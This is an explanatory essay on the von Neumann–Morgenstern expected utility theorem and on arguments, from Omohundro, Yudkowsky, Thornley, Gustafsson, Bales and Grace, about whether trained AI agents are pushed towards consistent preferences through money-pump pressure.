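# Expected utility as a description of trained agents: when it becomes accurate and what it says about their goals

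## Lotteries, consistent preferences and the expected utility theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk, where outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known. Its central result comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses exactly as though it had given every possible outcome a number, called the outcome's utility, and always took the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Such an agent is called an expected utility maximiser.

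Writers on artificial intelligence took the theory up because it seemed to offer predictions about advanced systems without any knowledge of how those systems work inside. The argument joins three claims:

1. An observer can describe any agent with consistent preferences as maximising the expected value of some utility function.
2. Training makes agents consistent by default, and perhaps does so early.
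3. The utility function in that description reveals the agent's goals.

Only the first is a theorem. It follows from definitions, and it holds for people, firms and neural networks alike if their preferences meet the conditions. Proof-checking programs can verify such a statement, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes out the axioms and the proof in one of them, Lean 4.

The second claim is about what particular training procedures do to particular networks, so no proof could settle it. The usual argument for it is based on avoiding exploitation. Arbital's introductory essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* says that an agent that avoids a specified kind of self-defeating behaviour will look from outside as if it had a matching kind of coherence, and that any lapses left in a powerful AI may be too subtle for people to notice. Riley Harris, summarising a paper by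 Adam Bales, splits the argument into three parts: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what expected utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three are false. Even if Bales is right, the theorem still holds, because it has no premise about AI or exploitation.

The third claim is easy to miss because the word "utility" suggests a connection to desire before anyone has argued for one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the classical case for maximising expected utility as a numbered argument, with this connection as a separate premise. The theorem supplies a function that represents the agent's preferences, and the further premise is that this function is the agent's true utility function. Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's mathematics supports that premise.

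### Preferences in a trained agent

Here, "trained agent" means either a reinforcement-learning policy or a language model. A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action or a probability for each action. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase its return, which is the total, possibly discounted, reward in an episode. A language model is first pretrained to predict text and then post-trained, when developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to shape its behavior. In both cases, the reward is a number that belongs to the training set-up, while the theorem's utility function is derived from the trained agent's preferences, so the two may differ.

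For a policy, preferring A to B can hardly mean more than choosing A when both are available. For language models, researchers mostly work with elicited preferences, which they infer from the model's answers to questions about which option it would choose. Both approaches treat preference as a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead understand preference as a judgement that one option is better, and think that this judgement explains the choice. If preference is just choice, an agent that must always pick something automatically has a preference about every pair of options, which is one of the theorem's four conditions. If preference is a judgement, that condition can fail, because an agent can pick an option without having judged how the two compare.

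Choices are also imperfect evidence of preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent may pick A at random while indifferent between A and B, so a single choice doesn't show whether the agent prefers A. Offering the choice may also change the agent's beliefs, if only because it now believes that someone is offering it this choice. The theorem is about the agent's dispositions, including what it would do in a vast number of situations it will never meet, and a record of past choices is only a sample of those dispositions.

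### Lotteries and the four conditions

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose the outcomes are a holiday, a dinner and nothing. Then (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is the lottery with a 20% chance of the holiday, a 50% chance of the dinner and a 30% chance of nothing, and a certain dinner is the lottery (0, 1, 0). The probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to one.

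Mixing two lotteries gives another lottery over the same outcomes. For example, an agent might flip a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then play (0.7, 0.3, 0) on heads and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) on tails. The chance of the holiday is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation for the other two outcomes gives the mixed lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The proof assumes that the agent cares only about those final probabilities, not about whether one draw or two produced them. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Game Theory* (2012), call this the consequentialist premise, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it as a fifth axiom, and Li builds it into the definition of a mixture. The assumption rules out any agent that values a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a holiday differently from a plain 25% chance, even if that agent satisfies the four conditions below.

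An agent weakly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as good as B. If it also finds B at least as good as A, it is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it strictly prefers A. Preferences over lotteries are consistent when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, meaning that it finds them exactly equal rather than lacking a view. The condition is harder to accept when the options have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which a reasonable judge might be unable to rank.

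*Transitivity* requires that an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. An agent that likes the holiday at least as much as the dinner, and the dinner at least as much as nothing, must like the holiday at least as much as nothing. Agents that violate this condition are the standard targets of a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

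*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If the agent ranks the dinner between the holiday and nothing, there is some chance of the holiday that it likes exactly as much as a certain dinner. The condition rules out agents that give one good absolute priority, so that no gain in anything else could make up for the slightest extra risk to it. Many people who think they would accept no chance of dying, however small, for ten dollars would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, and crossing a road carries a small chance of death.

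Slantchev's continuity axiom requires that, when three lotteries are strictly ranked, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one and some other mixture is worse. Given the other conditions, this is equivalent to requiring a mixture exactly as good as the middle one. Li's printed axiom also covers the case in which the "middle" lottery is itself the best, and there it requires a mixture of the best and the worst that is strictly better than the best, which independence forbids. Read literally, then, Li's axioms fit only an agent that is indifferent between everything. Slantchev's version avoids this problem because it applies only to strictly ranked lotteries. Lean can certify that a conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, but not that they are the axioms the author meant.

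*Independence* is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. If it prefers the dinner to the concert, it prefers a 10% chance of the dinner to a 10% chance of the concert, provided the other 90% is the same in both. The argument for the condition is that the third lottery never happens together with the dinner or the concert, so it cannot make either one better or worse. People nevertheless often break independence, most famously in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

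### The theorem, and how to build the function

Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four conditions, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The expected utility EU(L) is the sum, over all outcomes x, of the probability of x in L times u(x):

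EU(L) = Σ L(x) · u(x)

Conversely, if such a function exists, the preferences satisfy all four conditions. Peterson notes in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* that both directions need a proof, as does the separate claim that u is essentially unique. The result is a representation theorem, meaning a theorem which shows that preferences meet certain conditions exactly when a certain mathematical description fits them.

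The converse takes a few lines. Any two numbers stand in some order, and the order never runs in a circle, which gives completeness and transitivity. If EU(A) > EU(B) > EU(C), a mixture with weight p on A and 1 − p on C has expected utility p · EU(A) + (1 − p) · EU(C). Setting

p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C))

makes that equal to EU(B), which gives continuity. And mixing A and B with the same C, with weight p on each, multiplies the gap between their expected utilities by p. The gap shrinks but keeps its sign, which gives independence.

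This easy half of the theorem makes the description testable, because a single firm violation of any of the conditions means that no utility function over those outcomes fits. The outcomes have to be fixed in advance, since an analyst who may redescribe them afterwards can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

The other half is the surprising one, and its proof builds the function. The trick is to measure everything in chances of getting the best outcome. Slantchev gives a full proof on these lines:

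1. Fix the two ends. Because the outcomes are finite in number, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best one, b, and a worst one, w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between everything, and any constant function will do. Suppose from here on that it strictly prefers b.

2. Show that more chance of b is better. Compare a 70% chance of b with a 50% chance of b, with w otherwise in both. The 70% gamble is a mixture: 40% b for certain, and 60% the 50% gamble (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Since b for certain is better than the 50% gamble, independence makes the mixture better than the 50% gamble too. The same reasoning works for any pair of chances.

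3. Measure each outcome. For any outcome x, continuity supplies a probability p at which x is exactly as good as b with probability p and w otherwise. Only one p can work. If two did, transitivity would make the agent indifferent between two gambles of which, by step 2, it prefers one. Set u(x) = p. It follows that u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

4. Replace the outcomes. Take any lottery L and swap each outcome in it for the matching gamble between b and w. Independence guarantees that no swap makes L better or worse. After the last swap only b and w remain, and the total chance of b is the sum of L(x) · u(x), which is EU(L).

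5. Compare. Every lottery is now as good as a gamble with chance EU(L) of b. By step 2 the agent prefers the higher chance, and transitivity carries that ranking back to the original lotteries.

The averaging enters the proof at step 4, through the arithmetic of compound chances, and the proof never assumes that the agent averages anything. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the probability of b in the gamble that the agent finds exactly as good as that lottery.

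Let b be the holiday and w be nothing, and suppose the agent finds a dinner exactly as good as a 60% chance of the holiday. The utilities are then 1 for the holiday, 0.6 for the dinner and 0 for nothing. Suppose the agent must choose between a 50% chance of the dinner and a 25% chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise in either case. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the agent chooses the first. This follows from step 4, by which a 50% chance of the dinner is as good as a 50% chance of a 60% chance of the holiday, or a 30% chance of the holiday overall. The agent would prefer the holiday gamble only if it gave more than a 30% chance of the holiday.

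A single judgement of indifference is enough to predict a choice that the agent was never asked about. This makes the theorem useful in practice, but also risky to rely on. If the agent takes the 25% chance of the holiday instead, either it has broken one of the conditions or the figure of 0.6 was wrong, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

Slantchev applies the method to a commute. A car gives an 87% chance of arriving safely, a 12% chance of a minor accident and a 1% chance of a major one. A scooter gives 94%, 4% and 2%. The commuter is indifferent between a 4% risk of a minor accident and a 1% risk of a major one. Converting all the minor risk to major risk at that rate leaves the scooter with a 97% chance of safety and a 3% chance of a major accident, and the car with 96% and 4%. If arriving safely has utility 1 and a major accident has utility 0, a minor accident has utility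 0.75, and the scooter is the better choice because its expected utility is 0.97 and the car's is 0.96.

### Scale, zero point and the limits of a ranking

The choice of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding any constant gives a new function that ranks every lottery the same way. In the commuting example, tripling the utilities and subtracting one changes them from 1, 0.75 and 0 to 2, 1.25 and −1. The scooter's expected utility becomes 1.91 and the car's 1.88, so the scooter still ranks higher. No other changes to the utilities preserve the ranking of every lottery. Once an analyst has chosen numbers for two outcomes that the agent does not find equally good, the agent's preferences determine the rest.

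Temperature on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales behaves the same way, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales, but comparing two differences in temperature gives the same result on both. Likewise, calling one outcome twice as good as another because its utility is twice as high is meaningless, but we can compare differences in utility. For the agent in the example, going from nothing to the dinner is a bigger step than going from the dinner to the holiday, because 0.6 is more than 0.4.

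The choice of end points can also make an important difference in utility look negligible. In another of Slantchev's examples, the worst outcome is death on the way to work, and the best is earning $500, receiving a parcel and returning safely. Staying at home with the parcel and no pay then has utility 0.9995, and earning the money but missing the parcel has utility 0.9998. The two differ by only 0.0003 because the scale includes death, but the difference is still large enough to determine whether the worker goes in.

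Utilities also cannot be compared between agents on the basis of preferences alone. Two people may have identical preferences over every lottery even though one finds all the outcomes splendid and the other finds them all dreary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, without further assumptions, we cannot compare their utilities in level or in size. The same must hold for two language models, or for one model before and after training. If one model's utilities run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the difference reflects only the choice of scale.

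A ranking of sure outcomes constrains an agent's utilities much less than preferences over lotteries do. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a dinner and a dinner to nothing. If the holiday has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the dinner's utility could be anywhere between them. At 0.6, a 50% chance of the dinner is worth 0.30, so the agent prefers it to a 25% chance of the holiday, which is worth 0.25. At 0.4, the dinner gamble is worth only 0.20, so the agent prefers the holiday gamble, even though its ranking of sure outcomes is the same.

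Economists argued over this gap for decades. In the early twentieth century the ordinalists, including Vilfredo Pareto, held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences, so any numbers in the right order would do equally well. If they had been right, expected utility would have been arbitrary. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than order, and von Neumann later found a simpler version of this idea. Anyone who wants to measure a trained agent's utilities faces the ordinalists' problem. Questions about sure outcomes give only a ranking, and measuring the distances between utilities requires gambles or some further assumption.

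Even with gambles, the theorem's uniqueness result applies to an agent with preferences over every possible lottery, and there are infinitely many. A finite record of choices only narrows the agent's utilities to a range. Arbital's essay describes a hypothetical hospital administrator who accepts every option that saves a life for less than $500,000, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000 per life, and meets none in between. These choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000. The administrator may never have thought of a figure, and the essay states that its result concerns outward behaviour and does not establish any dollar value in the administrator's head.

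Slantchev writes, "People do not have utilities and they do not maximize expected utilities." On this view, preferences come first, an analyst picks numbers to match them, and it is a mistake to say that an agent chose something because it had higher utility. Other works, including *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, take utility to measure how strongly an agent wants something, which is a real fact about the agent even though the scale is conventional. The theorem is compatible with both views because it shows only that some utility function fits the agent's preferences.

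### Expected money and expected utility

Maximising expected utility is different from maximising expected money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 20% chance of £1000 and an 80% chance of nothing, which pays £200 on average. An agent that is risk-neutral about money values a gamble at its average payout, so it would take the lottery over a certain £100. An agent that is risk-averse about money values a gamble at less than its average payout, and might well take the £100.

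The cautious agent can still be an expected utility maximiser. Suppose its utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1000. The lottery is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent prefers the certain £100. It would make the same choice for any utility of £1000 below 5. The first £100 adds 1 to its utility, while the next £900 adds only 3 despite being nine times as much money, so extra money is worth less to the agent the more it has. Economists call such a utility function concave. If utility were proportional to money, £1000 would have a utility of 10, the lottery would be worth 2 and the agent would choose it.

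Maximising expected money can lead to ruin. The same book gives the example of an investor who puts everything into a start-up with a 20% chance of paying back tenfold, so the expected return is double the stake. If the investor does this ten times in a row, staking everything each time, the probability of ending up with nothing is about 0.9999999. An expected utility maximiser with a suitably concave utility function would decline the investment.

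Whether an agent is cautious or bold with money does not by itself show whether expected utility describes it. The four conditions don't limit how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as the agent gets richer, or require it to fall at all. But they leave no room for a dislike of risk beyond what the agent's valuation of the outcomes explains, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds this an odd way to model risk aversion. An agent could value every extra pound equally and still avoid risk, or value each pound less than the last and still enjoy gambling. Allais's choices are a problem for the conditions because no assignment of utilities to the sums of money accounts for the common pattern of answers.

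Every lottery so far has had stated probabilities, but decisions seldom come with them. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by replacing lotteries with acts, whose outcomes depend on the actual state of the world, and imposing conditions on preferences between acts. If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, they determine a unique set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs about the states, and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. The agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from these probabilities and this utility function.

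## Whether exploitable agents are pushed towards consistency

The expected utility theorem gives no reason to expect an AI system to have consistent preferences. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, tried to supply one. He granted that an AI that had developed in some complicated way might not obey any particular list of axioms, but he thought that disobeying them would leave it open to wasting resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own perspective, and holds that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser. According to *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a page from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, an agent either behaves as if it maximises expected utility or is open to losing resources with no compensating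 benefit by its own values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's essay on consistent utilities, made the argument familiar in AI safety. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If no utility function describes an agent's preferences, some series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, leads it into a certain and avoidable loss.
2. Capable agents do not accept certain and avoidable losses.
3. So capable agents behave as expected utility maximisers.

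The first premise is about the structure of preferences and anyone can check it by hand, while the second is a prediction about machines.

An agent suffers a loss, in the sense used here, when it follows a dominated strategy, which means that some other available strategy would have left it better off in one respect it cares about and no worse off in any other. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She would have done better to make no trades, whatever an orange is worth to her.

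### Pumping money out of a cycle

The classic money pump works on an agent whose preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an example about a job offer in 1955. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays so much more. She prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher utility than itself.

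An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even if nobody exploits it. Omohundro imagines someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person wastes time and energy driving in circles.

The essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim of the standard pump treats every choice as its last. Gustafsson agrees that the standard pump fails against an agent that knows the whole series of offers and reasons backwards from the end. Suppose the candidate knows that she would accept the third swap if she got that far. Accepting the second swap would then leave her with A and $60 less, while refusing it would leave her with C and only $20 less. She prefers C, so she would refuse. The first swap therefore amounts to buying C for $20. She accepts it and stops there, having paid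 for something she wanted.

The dean can get round this by changing the order of the offers, in what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump. He announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. The first is to pay $20 and keep A. If she declines, he offers B for nothing, and if she declines that, he offers C for nothing. If she declines all three, she keeps A and pays nothing. She again reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C over A, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A less $20. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept for free. The pump works because she looks ahead. A longer version extracts more than a million dollars.

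She could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse every trade, but she would then have to turn down C at the last offer while holding A, even though she prefers C. The first premise therefore looks fairly secure for cyclic preferences, because an agent with foresight has to act against one of its preferences to avoid the loss.

Cycles are only one way to violate transitivity, however, and Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump does not cover the others. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. The drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the extremes, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle of strict preferences that the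 classic pump could exploit.

Gustafsson's repair turns the cups into gambles. Let a fair three-sided die decide which cup the drinker gets:

| Gamble | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The drinker prefers G1's cup to G2's if the die shows 1 and is indifferent otherwise, so G1 should be the better gamble. By the same reasoning, G2 should be better than G3, and G3 better than G1. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. The repair assumes that a gamble is preferable if it is never worse and sometimes better. To defend transitivity in general, it must also assume completeness, because an agent may violate transitivity by neither preferring one of two options nor being indifferent between them. Gustafsson's arguments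 for independence and continuity also assume completeness.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise. Yudkowsky and others often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the cited theorems and concluded that none of them shows this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves losses. Dutch book arguments do involve bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, comes closest. It shows that a rule for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possibility a positive probability.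 But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to have them.

This dispute is partly about words. With the right assumptions, it is easy to prove a small theorem linking money pumps to consistency. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no round trip loses it money. Then if it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. One of Thornley's critics offered a proof along these lines. But an agent with a price for every switch has already compared every pair of situations, so the proof assumes completeness.

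Whether completeness matters depends on whether an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Thornley tests for this by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it has an extra dollar in it. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. In that case they have a preferential gap, which means they have no preference between the two options and slightly improving one doesn't create a preference.

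A money pump for preference gaps seems easy to build. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare B with either. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

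Unlike in the dean's scheme, nothing in the agent's preferences makes it accept the trades. Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it traded A for B. Since A-minus is worse than A, the policy forbids the second trade, and the agent keeps the album. Refusing that trade doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

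The policy requires the agent to remember, from one trade to the next, what it has declined. An agent that forgets it once held the egg will have no reason to refuse A-minus. The agent only has to remember the best of the comparable options it has declined, since anything worse than A-minus is also worse than A.

The agent also needs foresight. If it turns down A and its only remaining options are both worse than A, the policy forbids both. An agent that knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices, would not have turned down A. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences therefore assumes that the agent knows the trades in advance, reasons backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Thornley defends agents without foresight by arguing that their losses may be due to ignorance or poor reasoning rather than their preferences.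 That is a fair answer to whether gaps are irrational, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to a real system that seldom knows what the next offer will be.

Yudkowsky replied that transitivity follows because a trader can charge the agent a penny at each step of a cycle. When the agent has no preference between two goods, he argued, the trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle. He claimed that adding the complete class theorem gives the coherence theorem that Thornley had said did not exist. Thornley answered that the penny argument rules out cycles but does not establish transitivity, which is also Mongin's point. Yudkowsky's argument about gaps assumes that an agent with no preference between two goods will always agree to swap them, but an agent that follows the policy does not always agree.

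Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something a capable agent would do that is neither dominated nor the behaviour of an expected utility maximiser. He complained that a rock cannot follow a dominated strategy either, since it has no preferences. The egg and the album partly provide such an example. Suppose two copies of the agent each hold the album and are offered A-minus in exchange. The copy that gave up the egg to get the album refuses, while the copy that started with the album may accept. Their present options are identical and only their histories differ, so a utility function over the egg, the dollar and the album can explain a firm refusal by one and a willing trade by the other only if it treats the two options as exactly equal. Adding a dollar to one option would break that tie.

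Thornley made some concessions on transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might pick C, then pay a penny for B and another for A, ending up two pennies worse off than if it had picked A. With foresight, it would pick A at once, and would even pay a penny to do so to keep its later self from paying two. Thornley found that behaviour odd, perhaps irrational, though not dominated. He also accepted that the money pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming, and that advanced AI might be in that position.

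Gustafsson has a stronger money pump against incompleteness, designed so that a cautious agent has to pay. The agent starts with the egg and faces up to four choices. First, it can pay a dollar to keep the egg and end the game. If it declines, it can pay two dollars to keep the egg. If it declines again, it can take the album. If it declines that too, it chooses between the egg for free and the album less a dollar.

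We can work out what a cautious agent does by starting from the last step, where it has no preference between its options and might pick either. At the third step, it can take the album for certain, or go on and risk getting the album less a dollar, with no chance of anything it prefers to the album. Being cautious, it takes the album. The second step is therefore a choice between the egg less two dollars and the album, and it might pick either. At the first step, going on risks the egg less two dollars and offers nothing that it prefers to the egg less one dollar. So it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg without paying by refusing every offer.

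Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. At the last step, an agent that has turned down the album will not accept the album less a dollar, so it takes the egg. If it turned down the egg less one dollar at the first step, it will not accept the egg less two dollars at the second. The agent can therefore decline the first offer safely, with no need for caution.

Gustafsson considers this reply and rejects it. He assumes that what an agent should choose depends only on the options still ahead of it. At the last step the album at full value is no longer available, and the fact that it was once on offer is a sunk cost. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album less a dollar, so it is unclear why the earlier offer should stop it from picking the album less a dollar. If there is no good reason, rationality cannot require the policy, and the money pump works.

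This is a serious reply if the question is what rationality requires, which is Gustafsson's question. But the argument about AI requires that capable agents will in fact have complete preferences. An agent that reliably follows the policy keeps its dollar whether or not it is rational to look back at past choices. For the argument about AI, Gustafsson would have to show that such agents are unlikely to exist or that they tend to abandon the policy, and he doesn't try to do so in his book.

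### A set of utility functions

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that, without completeness, a single utility function can still respect every preference an agent has, though it will also rank pairs that the agent does not. In an example that Gustafsson borrows from Aumann, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the chance of coffee is high, and prefers the lottery if the chance of coffee is low. In between, there may be a range of chances at which the person has no preference, and no exact point of indifference. The proof of the expected utility theorem uses such a point to measure the utility of each outcome, so without completeness the measurement gives a range instead of a number.

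In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can capture such preferences exactly. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(x) · u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) · u(x) for every u in U.

The agent prefers one lottery to another only if every utility function in the set ranks the first above the second. If the functions disagree about which is better, the agent's preferences have a gap. If the functions all rank lotteries in the same way, any one of them is enough to represent the agent's preferences, and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

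Two utility functions are enough to represent the agent's preferences about the egg and the album. The first gives the egg 10 and the album 5, the second gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and each dollar adds or subtracts 1 on both. The egg scores higher than the egg less a dollar on both functions (10 to 9, and 5 to 4). The functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and they still do when a dollar is added to the egg. With six dollars added, the egg scores higher than the album on both functions (16 to 5, and 11 to 10). So an agent with gaps in its preferences can still make choices, and it will not turn down a large sum of money because it cannot compare two items of little value.

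John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, models such an agent as a committee of subagents. Each member has its own utility function, and the agent makes a trade only if no member objects. If the committee is offered the album for the egg, the first member vetoes the swap. No accepted trade lowers any member's expected utility, so no series of accepted trades can either, and the money pump fails. The committee doesn't need to remember what it has turned down. Its weakness is that it keeps whichever of the two it starts with.

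The committee can lose out by refusing trades. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades it is offered. One adds 3 to the first member's utility and takes 1 from the second's, and the other does the reverse. The committee vetoes either trade and gains nothing. If it had agreed beforehand to accept whichever was offered, each member's expected gain would have been 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so both members would vote for that agreement. An agent that keeps to the agreement behaves, over those two trades, like an expected utility maximiser that adds the members' utilities together. Missed gains like this may do more to close preferential gaps than money pumps do, but only in agents that can plan over many possible trades and stick to the plan.

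### How strong the pressure is

Adam Bales, whose paper Harris summarised, doubts both premises. On the first, he accepts that philosophers have offered money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and he suspects, against Thornley, that the one for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour. But nobody has one for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten chance of some terrible outcome, and the same to remove a one-in-a-million chance or any smaller one. This is strange, but each penny lowers the agent's risk, so there is no certain loss. Gustafsson, too, claims only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

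Bales's doubts about the second premise matter more, because they would remain even if every pump worked. The premise has some support, since developers work hard to make systems competent, less competent systems fall out of use, and AI systems increasingly help with development. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable. But company boards also face strong competitive pressure, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because exploiters are rare or because voting has other advantages. Bales offers the example only as suggestive, and a board is a loose analogy for a neural network, but it does show that strong selection can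 leave a known vulnerability in place.

He then considers whether removing inconsistencies is worth the effort. A vulnerability does no harm until something triggers it. A deliberate exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Consistent preferences also don't protect against fraud, threats or better-informed rivals, which are how people usually lose money to one another. Removing inconsistencies takes effort that the agent could put into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Choosing exactly as an expected utility maximiser would is computationally intractable if the agent represents the world in fine detail, and Arbital makes a similar concession about complicated problems.

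Bales adds a subtler drawback for an AI that trains its successor to be consistent. If the AI has cyclic preferences, a consistent successor must lack at least one of them. The successor may then pay for a swap that the original AI regards as a change for the worse, which wastes resources from the original's point of view.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. It still seems about right that pressure for competence pushes AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, mostly in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a real danger. This is much weaker than the claim that capable agents maximise expected utility.

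AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, reaches a similar position by a different route. It argues that there is a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence on any entity that has preferences. For this pressure to change an agent without outside help, roughly four conditions must hold. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation spread across all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Grace allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

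The third condition assumes more than it seems to. Grace asks by what standard an inconsistent agent would count itself better off after becoming consistent. Suppose it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and an observer will say that it has lost a dollar. But the agent's own preferences allowed each swap, so they also imply that $1 is as good as $2. A loaf of bread worth $2 is then worth both one apple and two apples, and the same problem affects anything with a price. The agent could as easily conclude that losing the dollar was no loss, so it has no more reason to become consistent than to become less so.

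Grace notes that people don't seem to reason like this and do seem to become more consistent over time, and she asks why. Part of the answer may be that some preferences are firmer than others. The job candidate's wish to keep her $60 is probably firmer than her ranking of the three contracts, so she changes the ranking. The money pump argument relies on this difference, because it assumes that the preference for money stays fixed and the cycle should be corrected. An agent whose preferences were all equally easy to change would have no firm preference to guide its corrections.

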